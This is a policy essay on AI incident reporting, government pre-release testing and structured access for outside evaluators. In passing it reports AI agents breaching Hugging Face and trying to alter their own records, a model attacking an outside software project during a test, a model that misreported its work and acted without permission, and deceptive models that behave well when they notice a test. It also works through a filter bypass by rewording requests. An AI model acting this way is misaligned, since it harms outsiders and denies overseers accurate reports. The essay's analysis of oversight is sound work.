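The main public account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which missed them. The account is fairly believable because it includes embarrassing details, such as the advice on June 27 to let the test continue, but OpenAI chose which details to include. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised the METR investigation to Mission Local but said it barely dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures. Calvin still considers it an open question what the company knew and when.

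OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the findings, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, the investigators included a statement at the top that OpenAI had not removed anything important that they had been unable to describe. OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone too, and the investigators made some changes. Readers have to trust the investigators that these changes didn't soften the conclusions.

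A month later, one of the investigators explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). The paper argues for evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a safety conclusion so that readers can judge it for themselves. This also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. The METR investigators published their methods but withheld their prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. That may be true of the agents' behaviour, but evidence transparency can't help with questions the investigators had agreed not to ask.

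### The UK institute's test

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an Anthropic model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

The incident seems to have been public by September 18, at most eleven weeks after the test, when the research organisation GovAI mentioned one that matches it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* gave detailed accounts in October, between nine and seventeen weeks after the test. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face breach took about six weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the breach and people were waiting for an explanation.

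AISI had some advantages over the METR team because it had run the test itself. It already had the records and could replay the scenario with other models. It found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which outsiders could not have learned from a summary of the original incident. But AISI was examining its own decisions, since it had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's separate assessment gave readers a second account from an organisation with different interests.

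California's reporting duty would probably not have covered this incident, because the part of the definition that doesn't require harm applies to models that deceive their developer, and this model acted against an outsider.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The EU's rules, for instance, do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI makes seven proposals, and the Hugging Face timeline gives some idea of what they would have achieved.

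The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to what OpenAI's team saw around May 26, officials would have had a report by about June 10, a month before the breach. A report on the June 27 alert would have arrived by July 12, while the attack was still going on. This is a strong argument for reporting near misses, but it assumes that staff recognise them, and the on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 might not have thought the alert worth reporting.

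GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood Research, but another company could refuse or agree to an even narrower scope. Better ways to trace an agent to its operator would have helped Hugging Face, which could not identify its attacker for several days. Rules on what data developers must preserve would help later investigators, particularly when agents have tried to alter their own records.

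The sixth proposal is to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Current incentives discourage this. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, and both companies that the Commission reportedly plans to investigate had briefed it before going public. Too much protection could let a company escape the consequences of ignoring warnings, so a trial makes sense.

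Finally, GovAI would require developers to make plans for fixing failures, with follow-up to ensure that they carry out the plans and share the lessons across the industry. OpenAI has published such a plan. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. Outsiders can't easily test that claim or find out whether OpenAI has carried out the rest of the plan.

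These changes would mostly benefit regulators and other developers. Legislators and the public would still depend on what those regulators passed on.

### Incidents that stay hidden

Researchers can study only the incidents that came to light, and the Hugging Face breach was discovered partly by chance. Hugging Face is an AI company that used AI to detect intruders, and it announced the breach within days. The owner of a dormant website is much less likely to notice an intrusion. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came from the agents' attack on its own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigators.

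Publicity may also lead companies to search harder for incidents. Google disclosed on September 18 that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A company that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the number of incidents a company has disclosed is a poor guide to how safe it is.

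The incidents described here also left traces on outsiders' computers or in their projects. If a model misleads only the staff who use it, there may be no outside victim to report it. If a company reports an incident to a government that keeps it confidential, the public sees no sign that it happened.

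## Which governments can test the models

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to wait for the company to report on it. Few governments can do this before a model's release. American and British officials test unreleased models under agreements with the companies, and the European Union has legal powers over models on its market. Nearly every other state relies on what others publish.

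### The main testing bodies

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to reviews before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

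CAISI has published some findings. In late 2024, for example, it and its British counterpart released the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But in June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and can test unreleased models only with the companies' consent. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. AISI publishes findings that a company might prefer to keep private, such as GPT-6 Astra's high rate of unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

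The EU's AI Office can compel companies to hand over documents. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. But the act does not require the office to test each model before release. At that stage, the office routinely gets the company's own Model Report.

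| Body | Basis for access | Access before release | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with at least five companies | Yes | Officials told it to pause public reports in June 2026 |
| AISI (UK) | Voluntary cooperation | Yes, with an interruption in September 2026 | Selected findings |
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | Model Report; power to demand more | No duty to publish its evaluations |

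### The framework that the White House won't publish

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which warned about the model's hacking abilities, changed American policy. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order's conditions include confidentiality and nondisclosure (DWT, 2026). Companies can refuse to give early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they can't opt out of the NSA's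 benchmarking.

The order is mostly about security. The Congressional Research Service sees it as continuing a shift away from the concerns of President Biden's revoked order, including whether models act in line with human values. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its work and acted without permission. A benchmark of hacking ability would not be designed to detect either problem.

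The order also called for a framework with the detailed rules for early access. The administration finished it by the deadline of August 1 and went through it with selected companies on August 4, but decided not to publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, distinguishes the benchmarks, which are classified, from the framework, which is only unpublished. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents, based on people whom officials had briefed:

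- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

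Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. This makes the tests a better guide to what the public will use, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems. The government may also learn little about models that companies use internally for months before release.

Leaving out open models matters more for security than for access to information. Outsiders can test these models themselves once they are released, but nobody can recall one if the tests go badly.

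Several groups have asked to see the framework. Senators had written to the administration by August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a lawsuit and on criticism from the non-profit Protect Democracy. A few days later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Democrats asked again in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

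The lawsuit came closest to succeeding. In September, Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the administration over documents it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Around the end of October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it would not produce key documents after all, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

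The companies the framework covers have therefore read it, while legislators who might want to replace it with a law are still asking for a copy. Smaller companies are also at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

A Semafor columnist thinks the government isn't hiding much because it hasn't yet worked out how to evaluate these models, and compares AI now to aviation in the 1920s. If the columnist is right, the administration would lose little by publishing the framework. The case for hiding the benchmark's threshold is stronger, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. That reason doesn't apply to rules about who reviews a model, how long they have and which foreign governments may see it.

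Critics also dispute that the scheme is voluntary. The June order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this licensing in all but name. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

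OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government can delay a release by asking. There is much less evidence for the think tank's hypothetical worst case, in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election. Still, outsiders can't rule it out while the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

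In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was not among them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without giving it to the institute beforehand.

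Anthropic's announcement did not mention AISI. It described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The British government replied only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

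On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a senior American official, who said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" and gave another reason: "they're American companies".

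The timing casts some doubt on whether the policy applied in every case. In the same week that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated at the top of its scale for hacking ability. American officials may have finished with GPT-6 Astra first, or they may have applied the policy unevenly.

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The effect on AISI was probably milder than with Mythos 5.1, when British testers had nothing to test. This time they could use the new models once they were on sale, but they would have missed the chance to report problems before the launch and to test any versions with the safeguards switched off.

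The US government then reversed its position. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its access. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

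The interruption lasted between five and six weeks, and neither Stan nor The Straits Times mentions whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1. The day after Narayan's announcement, outsiders still didn't know whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

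Britain is a close American ally with an experienced testing body, and it had a minister who could make its case in person. Most countries have none of these advantages.

### Which governments learned about Claude Mythos Preview

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of how information about a dangerous model spreads between governments, because Anthropic did not make the model generally available. The company gave it to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. A few American companies could therefore use the model when most governments could not.

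Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. AISI tested the model and published an evaluation the same month. Many other governments learned of the danger but could not examine the model. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what it might do to the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Jones does not list the countries that took part, so it is unclear how far the meetings reached beyond the large economies.

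| Group | What it had in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| US government | Discussions with Anthropic about the model's hacking abilities |
| AISI | Access for its own tests |
| Glasswing partners | The model itself, for finding flaws in software |
| Finance ministers and central bankers at the meetings | Warnings and discussion |
| Other governments | Anthropic's system card, AISI's evaluation and the news |

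A government in the last row could read that the model was dangerous and roughly how dangerous, and it could install the security updates that Glasswing partners produced for widely used software. But it could not use the model to search its own tax portal or identity register for flaws, and nobody else was likely to do that for it. Such searches are valuable. Narayan said in October that two British pilots with frontier models had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

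Governments can also lose access after they come to depend on it. The June export controls stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. It later restored access, but by then other countries had seen that the United States could cut them off without warning.

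### How other states find out

Some governments test models together. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Most states do not belong to it. The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. A later one compared models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Members learn how to test through these exercises and get help agreeing on methods. But membership doesn't include a right to see unreleased models, so it would not have given Kenya access to Mythos Preview.

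The International AI Safety Report reaches more governments. Its advisory panel includes people nominated by Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, the Philippines and more than twenty other countries. China also nominated someone, but the United States is not on the published list, although its government probably sees more unreleased models than any other. Panel members comment on technical points but do not control the text.

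In their report, Bengio and colleagues describe companies' incentives to keep important information to themselves as an institutional obstacle to managing AI risk. The resulting information asymmetry also affects their own work, because they summarise existing research and cannot demand a company's unpublished tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed drafts. They could have pointed out errors but had no obligation to supply missing results.

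Timing is another limit. The second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A ministry that relied on it alone would have missed the event that led the United States to rewrite its policy. Shorter updates between editions help, but an urgent warning would still have to come from somewhere else.

The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members. Its main advantage over the network of institutes is that nearly every country can take part in UN discussions of its findings. But like the International AI Safety Report, the panel is meant to assess existing research, and it has no power to inspect a company. If unpublished evidence contradicts the published evidence, both are likely to make the same mistake.

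Company briefings can be faster, but the company picks the audience. A state with a large market or an important financial centre can offer something in return for a briefing. States with less to offer can still be exposed to the danger. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but an attacker can use a model against a bank in a country where few people use AI.

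Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, made the case for poorer countries in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to how ready institutions are. He calls for "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data. These requests mostly concern the ability to build and study models, and he does not ask for other governments' confidential test results. This may be a sensible order of priorities, because the results would be of limited use to a ministry that had nobody to interpret them.

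### Compulsory testing and shared testing

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the voluntary American testing scheme could miss a danger: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It suggests that Congress consider whether to make some testing compulsory.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release, and for companies to be legally required to submit to testing. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, to run joint exercises, and to accept one another's assessments when the methods are equivalent. Microsoft would benefit from mutual acceptance, because a company that sells AI worldwide would rather go through one test than many.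 Smaller states could benefit too, since they could rely on a credible foreign assessment without building a laboratory. But Microsoft's executive summary does not propose that governments publish their results or share them with states that do no testing.

Making testing compulsory would close only the first gap the Congressional Research Service describes. A law could still define the models it covers too narrowly or allow too little time for testing. Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests are becoming less reliable because models detect them more often.

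Geography also limits which models a government can test. A British law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The EU's powers are similarly limited because they depend on a company putting its model on the European market. An American law could reach every American developer, but unless it also provided for sharing, it would make Washington's lead in testing permanent.

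Opponents of sharing usually argue that it makes leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each government holding a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly risk of a leak is then 2% with one government, about 18% with ten, and about 45% with thirty. Whatever the true figure is, the risk grows with the number of holders. Keeping everything in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

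Each extra tester adds less benefit than the one before. If one tester has a 50% chance of catching a serious fault, two independent testers have a 75% chance. The second adds 25 percentage points, while the tenth adds only about 0.1. In practice, testers often use similar methods and miss the same things, so the second may add less than 25 points. But AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra differed from OpenAI's own, which suggests that a second tester is worth having.

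These sums are a reason to let a few governments test the models and many more read the results. Most of the danger in a leak comes from the model's weights or from working instructions for an attack, and a government needs neither to know that its power grid is at risk. OpenAI told the public that GPT-6 Astra can break into many well-protected systems, so giving thirty ministries a similar finding about the next model a month early would add only a little risk. The finding would still need protection for that month, because a leak would alert criminals to what was coming and could move the company's share price.

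A small group of testers may also overlook problems that mainly affect other countries. American and British officials have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili, or whether it can break into software that only one country's hospitals use. States outside the group would need a way to request such tests. EU members can already make some requests through the AI Office, but non-members such as Kenya cannot.

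## Ways to let outsiders test without publishing everything

Outsiders who test frontier models include universities, non-profits and specialist firms as well as governments, and a ministry without its own laboratory could use their results. Anyone can try a public chatbot, but serious testing often requires versions of a model without safeguards, or the company's own records. A developer can give chosen outsiders access to these under set technical and legal limits, an arrangement known as structured access.

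### How structured access works

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative to handing out copies of AI systems. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and people use it over the internet. The developer limits what they can do with the model and stops them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

Giving outsiders copies of a model risks a leak. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access, but their proposals and those of other researchers suggest how a typical arrangement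 would work.

An outside group applies to the developer, stating who will do the work, which claim they want to test and what access they need. The developer vets the people and their security, and both sides sign a contract specifying which versions of the model the group may query, which documents it may read and for how long. The group's accounts expire automatically when that period ends. The most sensitive documents may stay in a reading room at the developer's offices.

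The developer logs who connects, which files they open and what they do. These logs help it catch theft, but they could also reveal the test questions, and the developer could then train the model to answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Security staff could meet both needs by monitoring connections and the amount of data leaving, while the questions stay hidden from everyone who trains the model.

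Scores and notes usually leave the secure environment, while the model's weights stay inside. The contract may require the evaluators to destroy their transcripts. It also usually settles who approves publication, and developers have a lot of influence over this when the work involves non-public information. OpenAI let evaluators publish without its approval if they had independently tested a model it had already released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Publication terms matter even more in embedded assessments, where evaluators work inside the company and see more.

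### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

**Access Level 1 (AL1)** is black-box access, in which evaluators send messages to the model and read its replies and written reasoning. They can use versions from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also switch the filters around the model on and off. The developer tells them which topics it excluded from the training data and how well the filters perform. With at least 20 working days, evaluators can find obvious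 weaknesses and estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

**Access Level 2 (AL2)** is grey-box access. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, see how the filters respond to each message, and read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Log-probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only for wordings they think to check.

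**Access Level 3 (AL3)** is white-box access. Evaluators can examine and change the model's internal activity as it runs, inspect the filters, and read full reports of the company's own tests. This gives them the best chance of finding hidden abilities or signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The weights can stay on the company's servers.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Companies often did not give evaluators even the time that AL1 calls for. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after receiving access. Under the EU code, four working weeks is appropriate for most evaluations.

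The labels are not yet used consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but move the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from AL1 to AL2. Readers therefore need to know which version a company means when it says it gave evaluators "AL1 access".

### Testing a biological safeguard at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops people from getting a model's help in making a dangerous virus, and a university group wants to check. The group starts with the system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used a reporting framework called STREAM to check what three detailed model reports included and left out about chemical and biological tests. STREAM would also help the group decide which missing details to request. The group then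 writes 600 test requests, has a biosafety officer approve them, and applies for access.

At AL1, the group sends all 600 requests with the filter on and gets no harmful answers, but by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of tries), the true failure rate for requests like these could still be as high as 0.5%. With the filter off, the model refuses 540 of them, so the filter stopped the other 60. The helpful-only version shows whether the model's answers would have been useful. If they are full of errors, a filter failure would matter less.

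The group can now report that the filter and the model's refusals together stopped these 600 requests, but it can't say much about whether they would stop an attacker who spends weeks trying different wordings.

At AL2, the group sees the score the filter gave each request and finds that 30 were only just caught. It rewrites those 30, and six get through. The group also fine-tunes the model on harmless examples to see whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. This test matters if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

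At AL3, the group can inspect the filter directly. The group uses the filter's internal calculations to search for wording that lowers a request's score, and reads the data the developer used to train it. The data contain almost no examples in Portuguese, which explains why all six successful requests used Portuguese terms. The developer can now fix this gap in the training data instead of just blocking the six requests, as it could have done at AL2.

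The group has also produced a list of attacks that work, which is an information hazard, so the list goes to the developer and perhaps to a government agency. The public report can still give the number of requests, the number of attempts at each, and the failure rate before and after the repair. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim a test was meant to check and how the test was set up, since the tools and software around a model can affect its performance.

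If the developer turned down the application, the group could still test the public product, though it might need legal protection. It could not tell whether the filter had blocked a request or the model had refused it.

### Whether deeper access changes the findings

Testers can find serious failures without special access. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Deeper access is most useful for showing that a safeguard holds, which takes much more evidence than the single bypass needed to show that it can fail.

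The most direct evidence that access to a model's internals improves testing comes from open models, whose internals anyone can study. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers who attacked a model through its internals found dangerous abilities that testers limited to asking questions had missed. Closed models may have different weaknesses, but there is no obvious reason questions alone would work better on them.

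Evidence from closed models comes from individual cases. SecureBio needed the filters off to discover that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading screening. METR and Redwood Research needed internal transcripts to revise OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face breach. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. None of these cases included a comparison of the same testers at different levels of access, so they don't show how much more testers find with each extra level.

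Models that recognise tests strengthen the case for deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it notices a test, so evaluators need white-box access to look for other signs of deception. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from this recommendation, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also acknowledges the underlying problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that even CAISI lacks the time and access for rigorous tests. It also warns that developers may move to models whose reasoning people can't read. That would make AL1 less informative, because written reasoning is one of the few clues it gives to why a model answered as it did.

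### Four levels of assurance

Even a tester with deep access to one model may know little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. Several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from more auditing.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors might conclude | What they could still miss |
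|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | They found no sign of a particular danger in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company followed its release rules for this model | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
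| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for things they can't see. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of its tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they can look into any part of the company and follow major decisions as they happen. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, and some take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might eventually need this level.

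They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but estimated that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

An access level describes what evaluators were allowed to examine, while an assurance level describes how far others can rely on their conclusions. Deep access is necessary for high assurance but not sufficient. The university group could have full AL3 access to the filter and still offer only limited assurance, because it spent a few weeks on one safeguard and relied on the developer's claim that customers get the same filter.

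Audits that cover only released products also miss risks elsewhere in a company. Auditors could have examined every model OpenAI was selling without learning of the research model behind most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach. For legislators, the assurance level is probably the more useful of the two, because it shows what kinds of mistake or deception an audit could have missed.

### The risk of leaks

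Companies often cite security as their reason for limiting access. To map the risks, Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts. In all, 39 experts took part, including people from AI companies, evaluators and governments. Google supported the project.

The resulting matrix rates the risks of each type of access, from asking a model questions to entering its computing infrastructure. These risks include theft of the model and access that continues after it should have ended. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. The table shows part of the matrix.

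| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Reading test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
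| Using the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access, and that asking questions and reading test results are the least dangerous overall. But even these two carry risks. Someone who can only ask questions may be able to train an imitation of the model on its answers, and test results can show attackers where the safeguards are weak.

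The experts based the ratings on their judgement rather than on incident counts. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real examples did not involve evaluators. In one example, criminals stole login tokens from a sales chatbot. These cases show how access can go wrong, but not how often evaluators leak anything.

The recommended controls are mostly familiar from ordinary cybersecurity:

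- Technical controls include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and systems from which users can't export files.
- Procedural controls include vetting evaluators, reviewing logs and checking that access has ended.
- Contractual controls include destroying data afterwards, reporting breaches, and telling the developer about a dangerous ability within an agreed number of hours.

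Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls, and would share responsibility for the contractual ones with evaluators. A university would therefore not have to build its own secure facility, but it would depend on the developer to provide one.

These measures answer most of the objection at AL1 and AL2. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to create significant security risks, and that existing safeguards can probably handle those that remain. The objection is stronger at AL3, where evaluators might learn enough to reconstruct parts of the model. A secure enclave could address this. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that can run the evaluator's questions through the company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tested its software for this with Anthropic and AISI, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials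 used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, it may be safer for evaluators to do AL3 work at the company's offices.

### Who pays and who chooses the testers

A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. For large developers, delay is probably a bigger burden than the price. Four weeks of testing can hold up a release, and the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer describe the final version. Engineers also have to set up access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contract terms and a single contact person to reduce this work. They also note that companies often undergo outside assessments voluntarily, which suggests the benefits can outweigh the drawbacks.

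The costs of staff, computing power and security checks are much harder for a university to meet. If access depends on who can pay them, a few specialist firms may do most of the testing. Those firms may also depend on the developers for their next contract.

The objection that developers choose their own testers is harder to answer. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how the Forum's members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, point out that the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations, whose results then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,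 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remain about the science and the field's independence.

Reports from honest evaluators can still mislead people if the company chooses which ones they see. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, independently of the others. A company with a faulty model has a 20% chance of getting a clean report if it hires one evaluator, but a 49% chance of getting at least one if it hires three, and it can then mention only the most favourable. Requiring companies to register every evaluation before it starts would reveal that other reports exist.

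Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs at AI companies, and that standard terms make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. They want a body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

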